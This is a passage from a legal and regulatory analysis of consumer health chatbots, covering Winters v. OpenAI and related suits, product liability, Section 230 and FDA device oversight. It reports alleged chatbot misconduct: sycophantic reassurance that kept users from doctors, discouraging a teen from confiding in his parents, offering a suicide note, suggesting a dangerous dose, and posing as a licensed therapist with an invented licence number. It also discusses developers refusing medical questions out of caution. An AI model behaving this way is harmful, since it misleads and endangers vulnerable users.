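Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury might well find that people don't expect a chatbot to talk them out of going to hospital. OpenAI could answer that every user sees a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Judges also reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and may decide that a language model is too technical for it. The complaint applies the test badly, because it alleges that a consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions during a mental health crisis", which has little to do with blood clots. The wording probably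 comes from earlier suits about suicide and delusion, and Winters's lawyers may be able to amend it.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury asks whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. It considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much more expensive or less useful that design would have been. California's version of the test helps claimants because once Winters shows that the design caused his injury, OpenAI has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. He objects to ChatGPT's memory feature, its warm and human manner, its follow-up questions that prolong a conversation, and its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He also objects that ChatGPT did not end the conversation when he was in danger, although it already refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Those refusals prove that OpenAI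 could make ChatGPT refuse a request, but a request for lyrics is probably much easier to recognise than an embolism.

OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, which suggests a safer design was possible. OpenAI's later improvements may also help Winters, because a California jury may hear about changes the maker made after the injury in a strict liability case, though generally not in a negligence case. In its defense, OpenAI could call witnesses whom ChatGPT correctly told to go to hospital, because the design's benefits count too.

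Winters also claims that OpenAI failed to warn him. According to the complaint, the only label read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." It did not mention medical advice, or that users might come to depend on the system. But Winters must show that a better warning would have changed what he did. In *Reyes*, the polio vaccine case, the court presumed this in the family's favour. Federal judges applying California law in drug cases have declined to presume it. Winters had already disregarded people who urged him to see a doctor, though he says ChatGPT's answers persuaded him to disregard them.

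Causation may be harder still. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at the defence firm Reed Smith, thinks it may be the best defence for developers of health AI. According to the complaint, Winters's doctors blamed the embolism on immobility, but they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If the immobility came first, the advice to stay in the recliner helped to cause the clots. But if the small clots came first, ChatGPT explained away symptoms that a doctor might have recognised, and Winters would have to prove that a doctor would probably have found the clots in June. OpenAI could point out that the paramedics did not find them.

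Finally, the jury would consider his own share of the blame. California juries divide fault by percentages, even in strict liability cases, and reduce the damages to match. If a jury valued his losses at $5 million and found him 40% at fault, he would receive $3 million. His wife is a registered nurse, which makes it harder to explain why he relied on a chatbot. But he alleges the chatbot told him that explaining his condition to her was "an impossible ask".

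### Whether advice is a product

Strict liability applies to products, so OpenAI could defeat those claims at the outset by showing that ChatGPT isn't a product. American courts have faced similar arguments about printed information, and the two best-known decisions came from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The earlier case arose from the 1964 crash of an airliner near Las Vegas, which killed everyone on board. The crew had an approach chart made by Jeppesen. The figures on the chart were correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, were the same size although their scales differed by a factor of five. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the court accepted that this mismatch made the chart a defective product.

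Ten years later, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the court refused to treat a mushroom guide the same way. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The judges compared Jeppesen's chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. They feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. In passing, they suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product.

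A chatbot's answer resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. It is prose, like the encyclopedia, but the system generates it for one person, who may act on it within minutes, as a pilot acts on a chart. Putnam's excuse that it had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia fits OpenAI poorly, because OpenAI built the system that generated the answer Winters received. The concern about discouraging useful speech still applies. Neither decision binds the California state courts, where Winters sued, because state courts decide state law for themselves.

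Claimants against chatbot companies cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* more than any other ruling. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal trial judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of her claims. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage, so the company could raise the point again.

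The judge did not find the app defective or hold that chatbot output can never be protected speech, and no jury heard the evidence. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families, including Garcia's. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Winters's case does not fall clearly on either side of Conway's line. The memory feature and the missing emergency stop belong to the app. The statement that his groin pain was not dangerous, which is what he says he relied on, looks more like an idea expressed within the app. His lawyers would probably argue that a system that often produces such statements is badly designed. OpenAI could reply that this argument would make every false sentence a design defect and erase Conway's distinction.

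Other courts have differed on what counts as a product. Lanphear describes a federal judge in California who compared each disputed feature of several social media apps with a physical object, and another in Florida who treated a whole dating app as a product because its owner had designed it, mass-marketed it and profited from it. *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles Superior Court decision, may carry more weight in a California state court. In that decision, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims against social media companies but let the negligence claims proceed. Winters has pleaded both, so his negligence claim could survive even if his product liability claim fails.

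### Section 230, the small print and the choice to rely

Internet companies have long relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts dangerous medical advice on a forum, for instance, an injured reader generally can't sue the forum's owner for publishing it.

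The defence looks weak for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's own model writes the answers. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's text and might sometimes repeat a website's mistake word for word. But the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it, and its original sponsors have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. Lanphear also expects the defence to have limited application to health AI. It would be awkward to combine with a free-speech defence, since the developer would have to call the same answer its own speech for one purpose and somebody else's for the other.

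OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use ChatGPT for medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Winters's complaint dates this restriction to October 2025, three months after his embolism. These terms seem inconsistent with ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Lanphear notes that a court may look at how the system answers when a user asks whether it is giving medical advice. If the answer contradicts the terms, a disclaimer may carry much less weight.

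A company may also try to use its terms of use to limit what it pays or to send disputes to private arbitration. California courts don't always enforce waivers. In 1963 the state's highest court struck down a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before admission, because people who need medical care cannot bargain over such a term. A chatbot user has more freedom to go elsewhere than a hospital patient does, so a court might decide a chatbot case differently. Even if a disclaimer has legal effect, it may not change what people do.

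OpenAI's other main reply is that users choose to rely on the answers, or misuse the product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes the same four claims about design and warnings as Winters's, and adds claims for wrongful death and unfair business practices. OpenAI blamed misuse and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that ChatGPT had also discouraged Adam from telling his parents and had offered to write a suicide note.

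If both accounts are accurate, a jury can learn little from the number of referrals unless it also knows what else the system told him. Lanphear writes that courts have been sceptical of misuse defences when a product's design encourages users to rely on it in ways its terms forbid. The defence is stronger against a user who hid his purpose or worked around a refusal than against Winters, who described his symptoms and followed the advice.

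### Duties borrowed from other fields

A claimant can also look for a duty that does not depend on ChatGPT being a product. Under section 323 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who takes on a service that he should recognise as necessary for another person's safety must perform it with reasonable care, even if he is unpaid. He is liable for physical harm if his carelessness increased the danger, or if the other person was hurt by relying on him.

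This describes Winters's story fairly well, since he says he relied on ChatGPT's recovery plan and stayed away from doctors. But he pleads negligent undertaking only against Altman. He alleges that Altman took charge of safety testing before GPT-4o's release and cut it to a few days to launch before a competitor. That claim is closer to section 324A of the Restatement, which covers people who take over a duty that someone else owes to the public. A claim against OpenAI for the advice itself would have to deal with the company's disclaimers, because a volunteer's duty covers only the help they took on.

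Pharmacists offer a closer comparison. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), Massachusetts's highest court held that a pharmacy generally has no duty to warn customers about side effects. But CVS had given Robert Cottam a list of his antidepressant's side effects that left out a serious one, and he could reasonably have thought the list was complete. The court held that CVS had taken on a duty to warn him properly by choosing to warn him at all.

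That reasoning applies to the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT whether Xanax, a sedative, would relieve nausea from kratom, a plant drug that can also slow breathing. According to the chat logs, ChatGPT warned him against the combination and then suggested a dose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports his family's claim that ChatGPT "actively recommended" the mixture. An incomplete warning may have been worse than none, because he could have thought that ChatGPT had considered the danger when it suggested the dose.

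Illinois's highest court recognised another limited duty in 2002. Heidi Happel's pharmacy had a record of her allergy to aspirin and similar drugs, but it gave her one of them without telling her or her doctor. The court held that a pharmacy must warn a customer when it knows that she has an allergy and that the drug is dangerous for people with that allergy. It reasoned that a phone call takes little effort. A chatbot whose user has typed in his drugs and allergies has the same information, and adding a line to its answer takes even less effort. But the comparison may not persuade every judge, because a pharmacist is a trained professional filling a particular prescription, while a chatbot has only what the user happened to mention and may miss the detail that matters.

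Winters also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. Under state law, breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. If the presumption applied, OpenAI would have to show that it took due care, and the court could avoid defining a reasonably careful chatbot. Winters also cites AB 489, which bans implying that an AI holds a health-care licence, but that law did not take effect until January 2026, nearly six months after his embolism.

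Several other claimants have made the same accusation. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosages and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he started using it. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering her off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Outside medicine, the insurer Nippon Life has accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence, because a woman used ChatGPT to prepare 21 motions against the insurer. OpenAI says this complaint has no merit.

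An old objection to such claims appears in a 1926 case before New York's highest court, in which a chiropractor had treated a patient without a medical licence and allegedly paralysed her. The court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, because the patient would have been injured by a lack of skill rather than the lack of a licence. The argument also has a practical difficulty. If telling someone what her symptoms mean counts as practising medicine, OpenAI breaks the law whenever ChatGPT does so, even when its answer is correct. A court that accepted the argument would in effect ban the service as well as compensate the people it injures.

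### The cases in December 2026

California's courts have brought many of the suits together under a coordination order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It covers suits filed in different counties, such as *Shamblin v. OpenAI* in Los Angeles and *Lacey v. OpenAI* in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the cases share questions of fact and law and will go through pretrial together in San Francisco. ArentFox Schiff writes that *Winters* has joined them. The order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or who will win. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

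Some of the cases are also in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He did so because a parallel state case would not resolve all the claims, so his decision does not indicate whether they are sound.

State governments have sued too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). A month earlier, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a licence number. A state enforcing a licensing law does not usually have to prove that anyone was injured, so Pennsylvania can avoid the causation problem that Winters faces. However, a win would mainly stop the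 conduct and not compensate patients.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will make it easier for claimants to sue over products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As Lanphear notes, it also covers AI that a company supplies as a service, and the company can't escape liability through its terms of use. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes these easier to prove.

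A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume them once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Someone in Winters's position would not need to explain how GPT-4o produced its answers, but would still need medical evidence about the clots.

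The directive does not fully settle whether advice is covered. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court had taken a similar position in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to rheumatic pain for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who kept it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that made the same mistake would be software, and therefore a product, but its maker could still argue that the advice was only information. National courts will have to decide, much as American courts must decide where to draw Conway's line.

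Two features of the directive may discourage claims. It does not apply to products on the market before its start date, such as GPT-4o, although a substantial update can count as a new product. It also provides compensation but not the punitive damages Winters is seeking, so European claims may be worth less to the lawyers who bring them.

### What lawsuits miss

Lawsuits come late. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Winters had his embolism 14 months later, and he sued a year after that. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so any verdict would concern a design that few people still use, though it might influence the next design. Suits can also prompt changes before a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week of the Raines' suit, although it may already have been planning them. Settlements tend to keep the evidence private and leave the law unclear, as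 happened in *Garcia*.

Small injuries rarely reach court. If the man who took verapamil with Paxlovid fainted and spent a night in hospital, his losses might be a few thousand dollars. Expert witnesses alone could cost more than that, and few lawyers would take the case for a share of the damages.

The standard of proof creates a further gap. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 people with a certain symptom suffer a serious complication, and that reassurance from a chatbot raises this to 3. The chatbot then causes a third of the complications among the people it reassures. But if a claimant has only these statistics, the chance that the chatbot caused his complication is one in three, and a civil court requires more than one in two. Every claimant in his position would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the harm its chatbot caused. If the rate rose from 2 to 5, the chance would be three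 in five, and all the claimants could win, including the two-fifths who would have had the complication anyway. Evidence about the individual can help. Winters has his chat history and his doctors' opinions, which is more than many patients with a missed diagnosis could produce.

Liability might also make the advice worse by making developers too cautious. Someone who follows a wrong answer can sue, but someone who gets no answer usually can't, because a company has no general duty to give advice. A developer that worries only about lawsuits will therefore prefer to refuse. Winters asks the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, and to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. That would protect people from bad answers but deprive others of good ones. How much harm withheld advice causes is disputed, and the risk-utility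 test at least allows a jury to consider the benefits. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep answering, since users can switch to another chatbot.

The fear has a precedent. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough drove two of its three American makers out of the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 Congress set up a no-fault fund, now financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove the vaccine was defective. A similar levy on chatbot subscriptions could pay for small claims that no lawyer would take. But the vaccine fund relies on a table of injuries that are presumed to be caused by the vaccine if they appear within a set time. Such a table would be very hard to draw up for medical advice, which can lead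 to almost any injury or none.

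## The view that consumer health AI should be cleared as a medical device

A regulator can act before a product goes on sale, whereas courts usually act after an injury. On this view, a company whose AI advises patients should first have to show the FDA that the advice is safe when patients use it. The FDA could then attach conditions, such as warnings the company must display, and withdraw its permission if the company broke them.

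Congress gave the FDA most of its power over devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that doctors placed in the womb, had injured thousands of women. No federal agency had reviewed it before sale. Many of the women later won compensation, but it could not restore the fertility some had lost. Reviewing health AI before sale would also help people whose injuries are too small to sue over. A company that had to test its chatbot on common drug interactions would probably have found the wrong answer about Paxlovid and verapamil before any patient relied on it.

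The amount of review depends on the device's risk. Makers of most low-risk (Class I) devices, such as tongue depressors, need no permission. Most moderate-risk (Class II) devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA "clears" it. If nothing similar exists, the maker can apply for De Novo authorisation, and the FDA writes conditions that later products of the same type must also meet. High-risk (Class III) devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

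### When software counts as a device

A product is a medical device under US law if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Intended use means what the maker says or shows the product is for, and FDA officials may judge this from its advertising, its design and how the company sells it. Under a rule revised in 2021, they may not infer a medical purpose only from the maker's knowledge that customers use the product medically. For example, a kitchen scale does not become a device just because its maker knows that people with diabetes weigh their food on it.

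In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including clinical decision support that meets four conditions. A program might get the Paxlovid question right, suggest either a lower dose of verapamil or a different antiviral, and quote the drug's labelling.

| Condition for the exemption | Answer shown to a doctor | Same answer shown to a patient |
|---|---|---|
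| The software does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a test or sensor | Met | Met |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines | Met | Met |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Met | Not met |
| It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software | Probably met | Not met, because no professional is involved |

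A program that gives medical advice is exempt from device regulation when a doctor reads the answer but not when a patient reads the same words. Congress relied on the professional to catch the software's mistakes, much as judges relied on doctors when they adopted the learned intermediary doctrine. Even the exemption for software used by doctors is uncertain if a language model wrote the answer, because a quotation from the labelling does not show how the model reached its answer. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* says the "jury is still out" on whether such tools can meet the condition on independent review.

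A product that doesn't qualify for the exemption may still avoid review. The FDA can exercise enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce its requirements for a product that meets the definition of a device. It has long done so for apps that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. In 2019 it proposed similar treatment for low-risk decision support aimed at patients, but dropped the proposal from the final guidance in 2022.

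### The January 2026 guidances

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on decision support and general wellness products. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave a doctor one specific recommendation usually counted as a device, because she had no alternatives to weigh. The FDA now intends not to regulate such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. A program that told the doctor only to halve the verapamil dose would probably not qualify, since she could also choose another antiviral. An opinion article, KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), objects that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate" and so left developers to decide. It also points out that the agency said very little about symptom checkers and health chatbots.

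A general wellness product is a low-risk product for healthy living that the FDA chooses not to regulate as a device. The 2026 revision extended this category to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, if the maker sells them for wellness rather than diagnosis or treatment. Generative AI can already fit in this category. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom used it to add personalised wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and Dexcom said it needed no FDA submission, according to MedTech Dive. A chatbot that recommends an earlier bedtime would probably qualify too, but one that attributes a user's tiredness to sleep apnoea and suggests a treatment would not.

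General-purpose chatbots stay outside device regulation because their makers say they have no medical purpose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company plainly knows that people ask about both, but under the 2021 rule that knowledge is not enough to establish a medical purpose. FDA officials could argue that inviting people to connect their medical records gives a service a medical purpose, whatever the company says. They have not pressed this argument, for reasons that are part of the debate over whether AI answers are simply information.

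### What replaced the professional in products sold over the counter

The FDA has dealt before with health information that reaches consumers without a professional, and the best-known case is the genetic testing company 23andMe. Its customers posted a saliva sample and received reports on more than 250 diseases and conditions, with no doctor involved. In November 2013 the FDA sent the company a warning letter telling it to stop selling the test without authorisation. The agency feared that a woman with a false positive for a breast cancer mutation might have unnecessary surgery, and that customers would change their own doses of drugs such as warfarin, a blood thinner, after reading how their genes affected their response. The company stopped issuing health reports to new customers.

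In April 2017 the FDA authorised 23andMe's reports on ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's, through the De Novo process. The company had to show that it read the genetic variants accurately and that untrained people could understand the results. Members of the public who read sample reports and answered questions about them understood more than 90% of the information. 23andMe also had to tell customers where to find a genetic counsellor and that the results could not diagnose a disease or guide treatment on their own. The FDA left out tests that people might use as the sole basis for major treatment, such as those for breast cancer mutations. A year later it authorised a limited breast cancer report, which covered three variants out of more than a thousand and warned that a negative result did not rule out a raised risk.

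The comprehension tests and labelling partly replaced a professional's explanation, and directing customers to a counsellor partly replaced a professional's referral. But 23andMe could test almost every sentence its customers would read because it had written the reports in advance, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its maker can test only a sample. A worried customer may also understand a report and still not follow its advice.

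The evidence for Natural Cycles, a contraceptive app that the FDA authorised in 2018, came closer to testing how people behave. A woman enters her temperature and the dates of her periods, and the app, which does not require a prescription, tells her whether she needs protection that day. Data on more than 15,000 women gave a pregnancy rate of about 1.8% a year with perfect use and about 6.5% with typical use. The typical-use figure reflects days when women misread or ignored the app, and the FDA considered that rate acceptable for a contraceptive. A similar figure for a health chatbot would be very useful but much harder to produce, because Natural Cycles answers only one question and its users usually find out when it has failed.

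### No generative AI device so far, or possibly one

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. A small company's claim appears to contradict this. UpDoc announced in June that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app the previous December, and it bills the app as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

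UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor prescribes the app and sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and a fixed formula calculates the next dose. No adjustment can exceed 20% unless the doctor specifies otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

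The FDA (2025) cleared the app as a drug dose calculator, equivalent to an older product without a conversational interface. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but no clinical studies. Neither document mentions a language model. The company and the spokesperson could both be right if the FDA does not count a device as generative when the model only handles the conversation. Even so, if the model recorded a spoken glucose reading of 70 as 170, the formula would calculate the wrong dose.

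The FDA has given a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI, whose chatbot is meant to support patients recovering at home after surgery. The designation brings faster and closer contact with FDA reviewers, but not permission to sell. The FDA has given the same status to several generative tools that help doctors read X-rays or pathology images. In a pilot called TEMPO, it lets some companies skip premarket authorisation while they collect data on real patients. One of these companies, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice on the telephone.

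Mental health has worried the FDA's advisers most. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices that would diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions, with or without a clinician's oversight. The FDA asked them about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then about versions sold over the counter. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that members seemed shocked by some of the questions and were occasionally lost for words. According to a summary on Mondaq, the FDA had not authorised any AI device for mental health at the time, and most of the few digital mental health devices it had authorised were prescription-only additions to ordinary care. People were already using general chatbots for mental health, and William Agnew, who studies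 AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some of these chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published its fullest thoughts on the subject on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA did not address whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could take years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's key guidance on AI devices in general came several years after its 2019 discussion paper on them.

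The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without direction, such as a risk score for heart disease; giving information that directs the user, such as urging someone to go to an emergency department; acting under a professional's supervision; and acting alone. For potential harm, recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy rates low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital rates high, even though the software only provides information. An AI that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would pose less risk than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

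Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a chatbot's answer any less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT's answers to him drifted in this way, and a test of single questions would probably have missed the change.

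The FDA is also considering whether to rate functions used by patients as riskier than those used by professionals, because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. This reasoning resembles that behind the exemption for decision support. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA itself links it to the exemption's condition on independent review.

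On these axes, UpDoc and a chatbot that its maker offers to patients for checking drug interactions both count as directive functions with severe consequences. The chatbot tells a patient that he can take Paxlovid with verapamil, which could cause his blood pressure to collapse. UpDoc tells a patient how much insulin to inject, and too much insulin can kill. Neither patient can easily check the answer. But UpDoc can recommend only doses that the doctor's rules allow, while the chatbot could write almost anything.

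The grid does not separate them because neither axis measures how often a product is wrong. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the independence axis to the probability of harm, since fewer people can catch an error when the software acts alone. That is different from the probability that the software makes an error. The FDA would measure error rates in testing, so the grid could still be a sensible guide to how much testing to require. But Covington's lawyers point out that the agency has not said how much evidence it would expect at each position on the grid, or how positions correspond to the three device classes.

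### An exam and then a supervised placement

The proposed testing resembles a doctor's training. The maker would first run the device through many simulated cases, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. It would have to test the finished product that patients use, "not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*. A foundation model is a general-purpose system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that other companies can adapt. A hospital chatbot and a diet app might share a model but differ in their instructions, their sources and when they refer people to a doctor.

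Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the ten areas the benchmarks could cover. They include how quickly the device recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, whether it reassures people too readily, whether it admits uncertainty, and whether people with little health knowledge understand it. Refusing unnecessarily and sending too many people to hospital would both count as failures.

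The FDA lists five methods for confirmation. The maker could run the device on old cases from real patients, or run it alongside live care while hiding its answers from everyone involved. It could also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's answers in real cases, or run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

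The choice of method matters a great deal for products that patients use alone, because old records usually contain a history that a professional took, and actors follow a script. Neither shows how a frightened person describes chest pain at home or what they do after reading the answer. A prospective study with ordinary users would show both, and the case for treating chatbots as devices is much weaker if the FDA doesn't require one.

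The FDA also asks what standard the device should meet. It might compare the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The median clinician is a demanding standard when someone without a doctor may otherwise rely on a web search, because a device somewhat worse than a clinician could still help him. But it is a lenient standard if the clinician in the comparison sees only the text that the device sees. She can't examine the patient or phone him the next day, so a device that performs as well as she does still falls short of ordinary care.

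Showing that dangerous mistakes are rare would require a lot of testing. If a device makes none in 3,000 independent test cases, the maker can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a dangerous mistake. If a clinician spent ten minutes judging each of those, that would take 5,000 hours. Language models could judge most of the answers instead, and the FDA seems open to this as long as the judging model is independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the model the device uses. But an independent model may still miss some mistakes because it makes the same ones, for example about verapamil.

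### What the commenters wanted

The public had until 19 October 2026 to respond, and more than 500 comments arrived (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing health-care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also wanted makers to be accountable, and called for "sandboxes" in which federal and state regulators would let companies try out products together (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

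The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and it asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. The Chamber's members include companies that make foundation models, and some of them would benefit if general chatbots stayed outside that definition. By contrast, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health.

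### The incentive to disclaim a medical purpose

Current device regulation penalises companies that are candid about what their product is for. Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model. One advertises its chatbot to people with heart disease, tests it on them and applies to the FDA. The other sells a general assistant that answers the same questions, but states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Only the first company has to submit evidence to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig.

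The August paper would not solve this, because it applies only to products that already count as devices. The FDA could therefore disregard "talk to your doctor" when rating a device's risk, while a similar disclaimer helps another product avoid counting as a device.

The FDA could try to close the gap by giving more weight to what a chatbot does than to what its maker says about it. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring already advise companies to reconsider whether patient-facing products they call educational fall outside the FDA's authority. But if ChatGPT were regulated as a device, OpenAI would have to show that it was safe for almost every condition a user might mention, or make it refuse medical questions. A narrower rule, covering only products that ask for medical records or offer personal treatment plans, would exempt most casual questions but probably include ChatGPT Health.

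European Union device law has much the same weakness, because it also depends on the purpose the maker states in the labelling, instructions and advertising. But once software has a medical purpose, EU law is stricter than American law in some ways. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in Class IIa, where an independent body must assess it before sale. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule has no general exemption for software used by professionals, so the Paxlovid program would face review whether a doctor or a patient read the answer.

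The regulation also has specific requirements for devices used by lay people, meaning those without training in the subject. The maker must design the device around their skills and reduce the risk that they will misinterpret its results. Where appropriate, the device must warn them when it has failed to produce a valid result. For example, a glucose meter can display an error message when the test strip is damaged. A language model usually has no equivalent warning, because its false answers can be as fluent as its true ones.

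### Approval can block a lawsuit

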